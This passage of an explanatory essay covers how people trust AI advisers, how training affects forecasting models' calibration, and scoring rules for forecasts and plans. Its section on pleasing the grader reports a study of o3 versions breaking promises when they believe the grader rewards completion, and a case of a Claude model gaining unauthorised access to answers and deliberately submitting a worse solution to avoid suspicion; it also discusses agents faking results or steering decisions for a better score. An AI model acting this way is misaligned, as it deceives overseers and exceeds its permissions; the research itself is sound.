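Earlier research found that people sometimes trust computers too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and sometimes too much, which they call algorithm appreciation. In aversion, people typically see an algorithm make mistakes and then reject it, even though they would earn more by using it. According to Dietvorst's theory, one reason may be that even the best available algorithm will seem to fail repeatedly when nobody can be exactly right, and people care too little that its errors are smaller than their own.

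The newer experiments suggest that the same person can show both patterns. Trust in an AI adviser starts high and falls quickly once people see its errors. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received the advice learned the correct answer each time, and they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%.

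On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A poor record therefore made GPT-5 less persuasive by a much larger margin than it did human advisers, which fits the drop that Liu and colleagues found after people caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer.

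Neither team told people whether their adviser was an AI. In the GPT-5 experiment, 94% of those who talked to it correctly guessed that it was an AI, but its messages were also about four times as long as the human ones. Some of the extra trust may have been a response to longer and better-informed arguments rather than to the adviser being an AI.

### Judging a decision by its result

People make a related mistake, called outcome bias, when they judge actions. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with everything the decision maker had known at the time. The students rated the same decision as better if it had turned out well. Students who were asked about results said they shouldn't count, but their ratings still depended on them.

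The manufacturer's choice of supplier shows how badly a single result can mislead. With a 30% chance of bankruptcy and the values used in the first section, switching is the better decision, worth 8 on average against 7 for staying. But in the 70% of cases where the old supplier survives, staying would have been worth 10, so a manager who judges the switch by what happened to the old supplier will wrongly call it a mistake.

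Luck matters much less over many decisions. If the manufacturer faced a hundred independent choices like this one, switching every time would be worth 800 in total. Staying every time would beat that only if more than 80 of the old suppliers survived, and the chance of that is about 1%.

The same goes for forecasts, so outcomes are proper evidence about a large set of forecasts but weak evidence about a single one, as the first section showed. The 52% of people who called the 70% football forecast wrong made much the same mistake as Baron and Hershey's students.

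A bad result can be a fair reason to investigate an action. If production stops after an AI system changes suppliers, the managers may reasonably suspect that the system ignored a warning about the new firm, and they may be able to check this in its log. Baron and Hershey's students didn't have this reason to consider the result, because they already knew everything the decision maker had known.

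### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Feedback and track records.** Prompt feedback has the strongest support, because it let the students tell good assistants from bad ones. Feedback on forecasts rarely comes in time, so the practical substitute is the system's record on earlier questions. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had been told or had seen were more accurate. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, so the record is worth consulting.

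To be easy to understand, the record should compare the system's score with a baseline, because people who prefer a coin toss to a model with 30% accuracy will probably misread a bare percentage. Even good information about a system's past only partly protects people from relying on it too much. Among students who were unsure of their answer, 61% followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times.

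**Showing uncertainty.** Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain a model's predictions were. They also cite another team's research on warnings that an AI may be wrong. Warnings that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the AI when they should. Some other measures reduced overreliance but slowed people down.

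Readers could make an estimate before seeing the AI's reasoning, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people were about as accurate without explanations as with them, so delaying the rationale should do little harm. But everyone in that experiment saw the AI's prediction before answering, so it did not test whether making an estimate first helps. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the students answered first, and many still switched to a wrong answer. Those who had been more confident switched less often. The rationale should still appear eventually, because it can reveal mistakes that readers can't see from the number alone.

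When Palta and colleagues showed people an argument for and an argument against each answer, wrong answers got almost the same ratings as they did without any arguments. Showing both arguments therefore removed most of the pull towards wrong answers, but ratings of right answers still fell by about 0.7 points.

A system could state both sides of a probability, such as "a 30% chance of bankruptcy and a 70% chance of survival". The experiments on wording make this a sensible precaution, but the ones described above compared one-sided wordings with each other, so they don't show how well it works. Stating both sides adds only a few words and stops a forecaster from reporting only the side that sounds better.

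**Judging decisions before the result.** Managers can avoid outcome bias by recording what they think of a decision, and why, before they learn how it turned out. This advice is based on how the bias works, not on a test of the remedy. If the old supplier survives and the switch starts to look foolish, they can also compare their later opinion with the one they recorded.

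## Turning judgements into training feedback

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train a forecasting system on judgements. The system answers the same question several times, each answer gets a number called a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward can be a score computed from what happened or be based on a person's opinion of how good the forecast looks.

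### One forecast, two rewards

Suppose a system in training answers the manufacturer's question four times, putting the supplier's chance of bankruptcy at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and the right figure is 30%. With an outcome reward, the developer waits until December and rewards each forecast with its Brier score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the average of the four.

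| Forecast | If the supplier survives | If it goes bankrupt | Average over many such suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 30% | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 70% | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.10 |

Feedback from a single supplier always rewards the wrong forecast most, because the 10% forecast scores best if the supplier survives and the 70% forecast scores best if it goes bankrupt. Over many suppliers, the 30% forecast scores best because the Brier score is proper.

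With a rating reward, a purchasing manager reads the four answers in January and picks the ones that look best. The manager may notice a mistake that an outcome reward would miss, such as relying on news about the wrong company. But people also tend to favour confident forecasts. If raters usually prefer "a 90% chance that the supplier will survive" to "a 70% chance", training moves the system towards 90%. Later bankruptcies will not correct this, because the reward does not depend on whether the suppliers survive.

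People can't rate every answer, so developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the system on the reward model's scores. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the system directly on these comparisons. Both are forms of preference training.

### What preference training does to calibration

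Concern about preference training goes back to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that turning a model into an assistant can hurt its calibration even while its accuracy improves. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a likely cause. They attached a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low one to another, then had reward models rate both. The models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer.

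Leng and colleagues reduced this bias by retraining a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of maths problems, a system trained with the retrained model had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

Studies disagree on how much of the harm comes from preference training and how much from the stage before it. In that earlier stage, called instruction tuning, developers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it to imitate good answers. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration and that preference training added little further damage. In contrast, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of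 one model and found that the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version given preference training with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Its explanation is that the first two stages use a proper score for predicting text and DPO does not.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models before and after both stages, using 22,267 factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least 95% probability to 38 wrong answers before the two stages and 596 after, and its calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Its accuracy also fell from 55% to 46%, but that could explain less than half of the rise in calibration error. Across the five models, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common.

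Results conflict even for the same family of models. Huang and colleagues found large increases in Qwen3, but *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the finished Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested. The results probably depend heavily on which questions are used and how confidence is measured.

These tests used questions with known answers, but the evidence about leading models is also mixed on forecasting questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi and found every model overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length. In Prophet Arena, however, Yang and colleagues measured an error of about 0.04 for GPT-5, lower than the market's 0.069. Their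 models saw news and market prices, which make good calibration easier. Bridgewater's researchers had to correct their models for being too cautious.

None of these forecasting tests compared a model before and after preference training, so they can't show what effect that training had. Preference training has made several small open models overconfident, but a leading model's calibration also depends on the rest of its training and on the information it receives. Anyone who plans to use a system for forecasts should measure its calibration on forecasts.

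### Training on what happened

Preference training can also use outcomes in place of people's opinions. In *LLMs can teach themselves to better predict the future*, a model wrote several forecasts for each of 12,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers ranked the forecasts by how close they came to the outcome and applied DPO to the rankings, which improved accuracy by 7 to 10%. The rankings leave out how much closer one forecast came than another, which a score needs in order to be proper.

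Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score as the reward. They trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model only headlines from before that date.

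In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a larger model with only 5,120 questions, all generated from news. They used the log score as the reward and kept every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9% to prevent infinite penalties.

In both experiments, the model worked from material that someone else had collected. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to search for news. It forecast each of 1,028 events at several dates, using searches for news from before each date, and they rewarded every forecast based on the final outcome.

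| Training | Model | Brier score before | After | Another forecaster on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.215 | 0.192 | Polymarket price, 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, 0.211 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.624 |

The scores in the last row are much higher because they add up the squared errors for every possible answer, as Brier's original formula did, and many of the questions had more than two possible answers. Scores can therefore be compared only within a row.

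Training made these models as good as larger or stronger ones, but not as good as the best human benchmarks. The model in the first row still did much worse than the market. AlphaBet's average log score was still 0.40 worse than the crowd's, so it typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

Ye and colleagues also tested what the model had learned. They had several models forecast, without searching, from the articles that the trained and untrained versions had found. Every model's Brier score was better with the trained version's articles than with the untrained version's, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained version itself did better than the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any, so a good part of what it learned was probably how such questions tend to turn out.

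*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, outside the training set, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a log scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That is like assigning 69% probability to the correct outcome every time instead of 65%, and it put the model marginally ahead of the leading general models in the test. Without Mantic's research and its tools for building probabilities, the same training raised the score by 3 points instead of 7. Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score limits the penalty for a single bad forecast to 1.

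### Waiting for answers, or making questions from news

A developer who trains a model on questions about future events has to wait for the outcomes before rewarding its forecasts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept this wait to a day. At 8 p.m. each day, the system forecast up to 500 events that should resolve by the next evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The next evening, a program looked up the outcomes, attached rewards to the stored forecasts and updated the model. After eight days, three small models had improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

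However, Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of the questions because they had no answer when the program checked. Some of those events had been postponed or cancelled, so the models had fewer chances to learn that scheduled events don't always happen on time. The method also trains models to forecast one day ahead. A system trained this way to predict bankruptcies a year ahead would get its first reward only after a year.

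Most developers therefore train on past events that the model has not seen. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and kept 52,000. The most important filter removed clues to the answer. Over 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks contained the answer, for instance in the background text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, probably because it learned to look for such clues. Training on 30,000 questions without the clues improved its forecasts, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them more.

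### Rewarding an answer and a confidence together

Many of these questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model has to name someone and state its confidence. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives it no reason to state that confidence honestly. If the reward is the Brier score alone, the model can get a perfect score by naming someone who has no chance and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports one run in which a model trained this way on maths problems was almost perfectly calibrated but answered only 0.13% of them correctly.

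Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the two together. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

Suppose the answer has probability p of being correct. The expected reward then works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, and the second is zero only if the model states its true confidence. Together, they favour choosing the best answer and reporting confidence in it accurately.

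The log score would not work here. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0.

On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, training with the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. On six other sets of questions, training on correctness alone raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the combined reward lowered it to 0.21.

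Even this reward gives a model little reason to try hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of only 0.1² = 0.01, barely above the 0 for giving up. When Chandak and colleagues used the same reward for forecasting, about 40% of their model's answers were "Unknown", given with almost no confidence. They then counted correctness twice, which raises the expected reward in the 10% example to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The forecasts became more accurate and stayed as well calibrated as before.

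### How an algorithm can spoil a proper score

Training with a proper score can still produce bad forecasts if the training algorithm changes the score. GRPO, a popular algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

Suppose the right figure is again 30%, and the system answers 29% and 31%. If the supplier survives, 29% scores 0.006 above the average of the two. If the supplier goes bankrupt, 29% scores 0.014 below it. Over many suppliers these differences cancel out, since 0.7 × 0.006 equals 0.3 × 0.014. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, turns them into +1 and −1, so the lower forecast gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The lower forecast still gains when the answers are near 20% or 10%, so the forecasts keep falling.

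In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 39% of the model's forecasts with the division were below 10% or above 90%, and many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. Only 8% were that extreme when the division was removed. But the version without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote gibberish, so the researchers had to add penalties for both. Ye and colleagues later confirmed that the division worsens both the Brier score and the log score while leaving accuracy about the same, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the problem.

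### Leakage between training questions

A model can learn facts about the world from its rewards. Suppose a supplier went bankrupt in June, and a model trains first on whether that happened and then on whether the supplier's largest customer ran short of parts in May. The first reward makes the bankruptcy seem more likely to the model, so it can answer the second question correctly partly by using what it learned about a later event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about who will win an election followed by one about who will win the primaries.

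Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model then practises forecasting only a short way ahead. By the time it reaches an event in December, it has already learned from its rewards about events up to November. Paleka and colleagues suggest penalising memorisation instead, but do not have a method for doing so.

Turtel and colleagues (2025) presented questions in date order and showed the model each question only once, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order. That is mildly reassuring, but each of their questions came from a different article, which may have made closely related questions less common. In AlphaBet, each event is forecast at nearly four dates on average, and all forecasts of an event share one outcome, so the 3,965 training forecasts provide much less independent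 evidence than forecasts of 3,965 separate events would.

### Learning to please the grader

A system may also learn to aim at whatever gives it the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the opposite. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

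An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, so its honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn a reward. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, also rose during training.

These were coding and honesty tasks, so applying the result to forecasting is partly guesswork. If a person or an AI model grades forecasts by reading the rationales, a system can learn which arguments and tones the grader likes. If the reward comes from outcomes, the system mostly has to be right to score well, unless the grader makes predictable mistakes. In *Future-as-Label*, another AI model determined the outcomes without seeing the forecasts, and Turtel and colleagues argue that its errors therefore only add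 noise. That is true of random errors, but if the model tends to answer No whenever it finds no news, a system in training can learn to forecast No for obscure events, whether or not they happen.

### Rewarding steps or results

Plans and actions have no equivalent of the Brier score. Once the outcome of a forecast is known, a developer can calculate the reward for 10%, 30% or any other probability the system might have given. For a plan or an action, the developer usually sees only the result of the option the system chose. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message sent to one department. The result shows whether that was the right department, but if it wasn't, the developer still doesn't know which one was.

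Rewards for plans and actions therefore usually rest on a person's approval, a rubric or a short-run result. Rewarding approval can reinforce bad advice, as in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, where satisfaction rose while customers ended up worse off. A rubric covers only what its author thought of. Rewarding short-run results might favour a cheap supplier whose parts start to fail in the second year.

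Developers can also choose whether to reward the steps of a forecast (the searches and reasoning) or its result (the score). Rewarding the steps gives immediate feedback that depends less on luck, and it lets developers penalise a system for reading about the wrong company. But a system can learn to write reasoning that satisfies the rubric without forecasting any better. Han and colleagues make this objection to Echo, a forecasting system that the company UniPat AI trained on rubric scores.

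Results are a fairly safe target for forecasts because there are few ways to cheat. If a system can only report a probability, and its report doesn't affect the event, it can raise its expected score only by getting closer to the true probability. An AI agent rewarded for punctual deliveries has many more options, from choosing a better supplier to bullying the old one or changing the dates in the goods-received log. Højmark and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. The score alone would not have revealed this. For actions, developers therefore also need to check the steps, including whether the system had permission to take them.

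A forecaster that searches the web also takes actions. FutureWorld's models could visit prediction markets and copy the price, which would earn a good reward without teaching them much about forecasting. Developers can reward a probability based on the outcome and still restrict the actions the system takes to produce that probability.

The argument for rewarding results fails when a forecast influences the event. *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, states the necessary assumption that outcomes are independent of the model. Suppose the supplier's bank reads the forecasts. An honest forecast of 30% changes nothing and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecast of 90% alarms the bank, which cuts off credit and raises the chance of bankruptcy to 90%. This forecast has a better expected score, 0.09, so the forecast that makes bankruptcy more likely gets the higher expected reward.

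Training on past events doesn't reward a system for influencing the outcome, because nothing it reports today can change what happened in 2024. Training on live questions can create that reward if anyone acts on the forecasts before the questions resolve. A developer can prevent this by keeping the training forecasts private until then.

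## Using forecasts to choose between plans

People are poor at judging plans just by looking at them, but they can ask the simpler question of what would happen if they adopted each one. The answer is a conditional forecast. A manager who can't tell whether a plan is sound can still compare a plan with a 60% chance of success to one with a 5% chance. De Neufville notes that assembling human forecasters to analyse many alternatives is often too slow and expensive, and argues that AI could make this kind of help available to everyone.

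Suppose the manufacturer wants to cut the cost of a part by 10% within a year. It could move its orders to a new firm (plan A) or ask its current supplier for a discount (plan B). If it chooses A, nobody will learn whether B would have worked, so nobody can score the forecast for B.

Picking the plan with the highest forecast also leads to disappointment, even when the forecaster is honest. Suppose twenty plans are equally good, and the errors in their forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the twenty forecasts will be about 19 points too high on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

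### A forecaster that gains from a bad choice

Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success, plan B has a 5% chance, and the forecaster knows this. The manufacturer adopts the plan with the higher forecast and gives the forecaster a Brier score on that plan alone. If the forecaster is honest, the manufacturer adopts A, and the forecaster's expected score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If the forecaster instead says 4% for A and 5% for B, the manufacturer adopts B, and the expected score is

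0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

A lower score is better, so the forecaster gains by steering the manufacturer towards a predictable failure. Nobody will catch the lie about A, because nobody will try A. The forecaster's record will look excellent, because B will probably fail as forecast.

The Brier score still rewards an honest forecast for whichever plan the manufacturer adopts. But if a plan's chance of success is p, an honest forecaster expects a score of p(1 − p), which is worst when p is 50%. Because plan B has a 5% chance, the forecaster can expect a better score by understating the chance of success of any plan whose chance is between 5% and 95%, so that the manufacturer adopts B instead.

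The log score has the same problem as the Brier score. Both are symmetric, meaning they treat success and failure alike, so a plan that will almost certainly fail is as attractive to the forecaster as one that will almost certainly succeed. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule works when the decision maker always takes the plan that looks best.

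Forecasters in a market can have a different reason to mislead. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's price, and that bet pays off only if the manager hires A. The expert can therefore profit by pushing B's price below 70% so that the manager hires A, even though the expert thinks B is more likely to finish on time.

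An AI system learns to do this only if a developer rewards it for its forecasts about plans that people adopted on its advice.

### Leaving some choices to chance

Chen and colleagues remove the incentive by making the choice partly random. Suppose the manufacturer adopts the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice it made. An honest forecaster's expected score is

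0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.2875

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't improve its expected score by influencing the choice. If it forecasts 4% for A, its expected score worsens to about 0.60, because the manufacturer will now sometimes try A and observe the result.

The repair requires the manufacturer to adopt the bad plan, B, one time in ten, which lowers its average chance of success from 60% to 54.5%. It could reduce that to one time in a hundred, but it would then have to multiply B's score by 100. If B succeeded after a forecast of 5%, the forecaster's score would be about 90, whereas an ordinary Brier score can't exceed 1. A few such scores could outweigh all the others in training. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can make honesty the only best strategy unless every option has some chance of adoption. They also admit that a manager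 who knowingly risks hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible". Once the forecasts are in, the manager has a strong incentive to ignore the lottery.

Random choice is more practical when there are many small decisions. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether published results would hold up if someone repeated the studies. A simple version gives every study a 5% chance of being repeated and multiplies the payoffs by 20. Repeating the wrong study wastes some effort, but moving all the orders to the wrong supplier could close a factory.

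### Giving the adviser a share in the result

Another fix is to treat success and failure differently. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that the rules that make an adviser honest about the best plan all amount to giving or selling it shares in the result. In the simplest version, the adviser gets $1 if the chosen plan succeeds. It expects $0.60 from plan A and $0.05 from plan B, so it recommends A. However, because the payment is fixed, the adviser has no reason to report 60% for A rather than 90%.

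Selling the adviser shares at rising prices solves this, because the adviser buys more when it thinks success is more likely. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues from the previous section, c − (q − c)², works this way if q is the forecast and c is 1 when the chosen plan succeeds and 0 when it fails. A forecast of q is equivalent to buying 2q shares, each worth 1 if the plan succeeds, for a total of q². An honest adviser's expected reward is 0.36 for recommending plan A and 0.0025 for recommending plan B. The adviser now maximizes its expected reward by recommending the best plan and reporting its true probability of success.

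Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such rules can elicit only the average value of the recommended plan. In the first section's example, staying with the old supplier had a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth 0, for an average of 7. An adviser gets the same expected reward for recommending that gamble as for recommending a plan certain to be worth 7, so it has no incentive to tell the manufacturer whether the plan is risky. Adding a bonus for accurately forecasting the risk of bankruptcy would make the adviser prefer predictable plans again.

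The shares also give the adviser a reason to want the plan to succeed, which an ordinary forecaster doesn't have. This is useful if the adviser can only give advice and the manufacturer has defined success well. If success means only a 10% lower price, the adviser gains nothing by warning about quality. An adviser that can also take actions may fake success, like any agent rewarded for results. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any of several advisers bet on failure, since that adviser would profit from bad advice.

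Some advisers stand to gain from a decision even if no one pays them for their forecasts. A system owned by a freight company, for example, might favour distant suppliers because longer shipments earn the company more. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that cancel out what the expert gains from the decision. Setting these payments requires a good estimate of that gain.

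### Rival forecasters and outcomes that everyone sees

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids both the lottery and the shares by using two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own result minus the other's, and the manufacturer uses the more optimistic forecast for each plan. Suppose one forecaster lies and says 4% for A, while the other honestly says 60%. The manufacturer still adopts A, and the liar expects to lose by 0.56², or about 0.31. If the liar instead says 61% for B, the manufacturer adopts B, and the liar expects to lose by the same amount.

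This works less well when both forecasters make the same mistake, as two copies of one model often would. If they have different information, following the more optimistic one also favours plans that one of them has overrated.

Sometimes the manufacturer can avoid the problem by asking about something it will observe whichever option it chooses. *Beyond Self-Resolution* suggests scoring a recommendation by the value that following it would have produced, given what happened, even if nobody followed it. The bankruptcy register makes this possible for the original choice of supplier. With the values from the first section, advice to stay scores 10 if the old supplier survives and 0 if it fails, and advice to switch scores 8 either way. This assumes that the choice doesn't affect whether the old supplier goes bankrupt, and that the new firm would have delivered.

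### Why "if we do X, Y follows" need not mean that X causes Y

An accurate conditional forecast can still lead to the wrong choice. For example, suppose firms mostly change suppliers when parts are scarce.

| Situation | How often | Firms that switch | On time after switching | On time after staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 30% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Normal supply | 70% | 10% | 95% | 90% |

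Switching helps in both situations. But 77% of the firms that switch do so during a shortage, so only 60% of them get their parts on time, compared with 86% of the firms that stay. A forecaster who doesn't know the situation should so give a 60% chance that parts arrive on time "if the firm switches" and 86% "if it stays". Both forecasts are correct, but a manager who picks the option with the higher forecast will stay, which is the worse choice.

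Statisticians write the probability of Y among cases where X happens as P(Y | X), and the probability of Y if someone makes X happen as P(Y | do(X)). In the example, P(Y | do(X)) is 81.5% for switching and 75% for staying. A lottery would reveal these figures because it would make firms switch equally often in shortages and in normal times. It would also remove the forecaster's incentive to lie.

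The blogger Dynomight gives a corporate example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Traders might think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard rumours that the chair of the board hates him. If the chair fired Musk, the rumours would look true, and traders would expect the chair to keep trying to hurt him, perhaps by damaging the company. The share price "if Musk is fired" would then be low even though firing him would help. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, describes an imaginary society that makes a wrong decision for a similar reason.

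Alexander argues that no wording of a conditional market can fix this, but that a user can ask an AI forecaster for the causal effect. After seeing a draft of that essay, FutureSearch added such forecasts to its product. They estimate what the user needs to know, but nobody can grade them individually, so a user has to trust them based on the system's record on other forecasts.

### Hanson's case for decision markets

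The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to guide decisions. Traders bet on the result of each option, the decision maker takes the option whose market price forecasts the best result, and traders in the other markets get their money back. Hanson calls this futarchy when governments do it. The attraction is that anyone who knows something useful can profit by revealing it through their trades.

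Dynomight's main challenge uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and pays $1 per share if it lands heads. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment and revealed which way coin B always lands a day before the close. Until then, traders priced B far above A, although A was more likely to land heads.

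The traders were behaving sensibly. Each share would pay $1 if B turned out to be the heads coin, and otherwise the organiser would flip A and refund them. Any price below $1 was therefore a good deal. This would be true even if B had only a 10% chance of being the heads coin, so early prices can favour a very bad option.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. He proposes letting insiders trade and announcing the time of the decision shortly before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can open a market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. Prices in Bailey's experiment did become accurate once everyone knew what coin B was.

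A commenter on Dynomight's post adds that the bias mostly affects options that seem unlikely to win. Buying shares in a bad option is safe only while the organiser is likely to cancel that market. If the price rises enough for the option to win, the buyers will lose money, so they have a reason to sell. The winning option's price may therefore be fairly reliable even when the prices of the losing options are not.

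Hanson's remedies work well for the coin example but less well for the Tesla example, where the missing information is one person's private motive. The price would reflect that motive only if someone who knew it could trade. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but suggests treating their prices like any other correlation, as one piece of evidence to consider sceptically.

### How well people judge AI plans

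People are bad at judging AI plans directly, without using forecasts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant that wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, which is a rough conditional forecast. The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could not change anything.

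| Task | Experts found a flaw in the plan | People trusted it | The assistant succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | Yes | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit-card bill | Yes | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Yes | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | No | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | No | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | No | 81% | 6% |

In the study by He and colleagues, trust hardly varied across tasks, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. The trip plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The study counts trust as correct only when the plan has no flaws, which is a little harsh for the credit-card task, where the flawed plan usually worked. Comparing trust with actual success avoids that problem, and people still seem poor at telling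 good plans from bad ones.

When people edited the plans, they slightly improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality of each of the three sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Approving or correcting each step during the work was more useful on the trip, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The assistant used GPT-3.5 Turbo. A current one would fail much less often, but people might not be better at noticing its failures.

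### Agents that act against their own forecasts

A system that forecasts well may still choose badly. Betting shows why, because a bettor has to decide how much to stake as well as what is likely. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for making money grow over many bets, says to stake this fraction of it:

(rp − (1 − p)) / r

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked. At even odds (r = 1), a bettor who believes in a 60% chance should stake 20%. If the true chance is 52%, the bet is still favourable, but 20% is far too much. After 100 such bets, the typical bettor would have about 29% of the original money left.

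*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had leading models bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Every model lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task harder. The losses could come from poor forecasts or from poor use of good ones.

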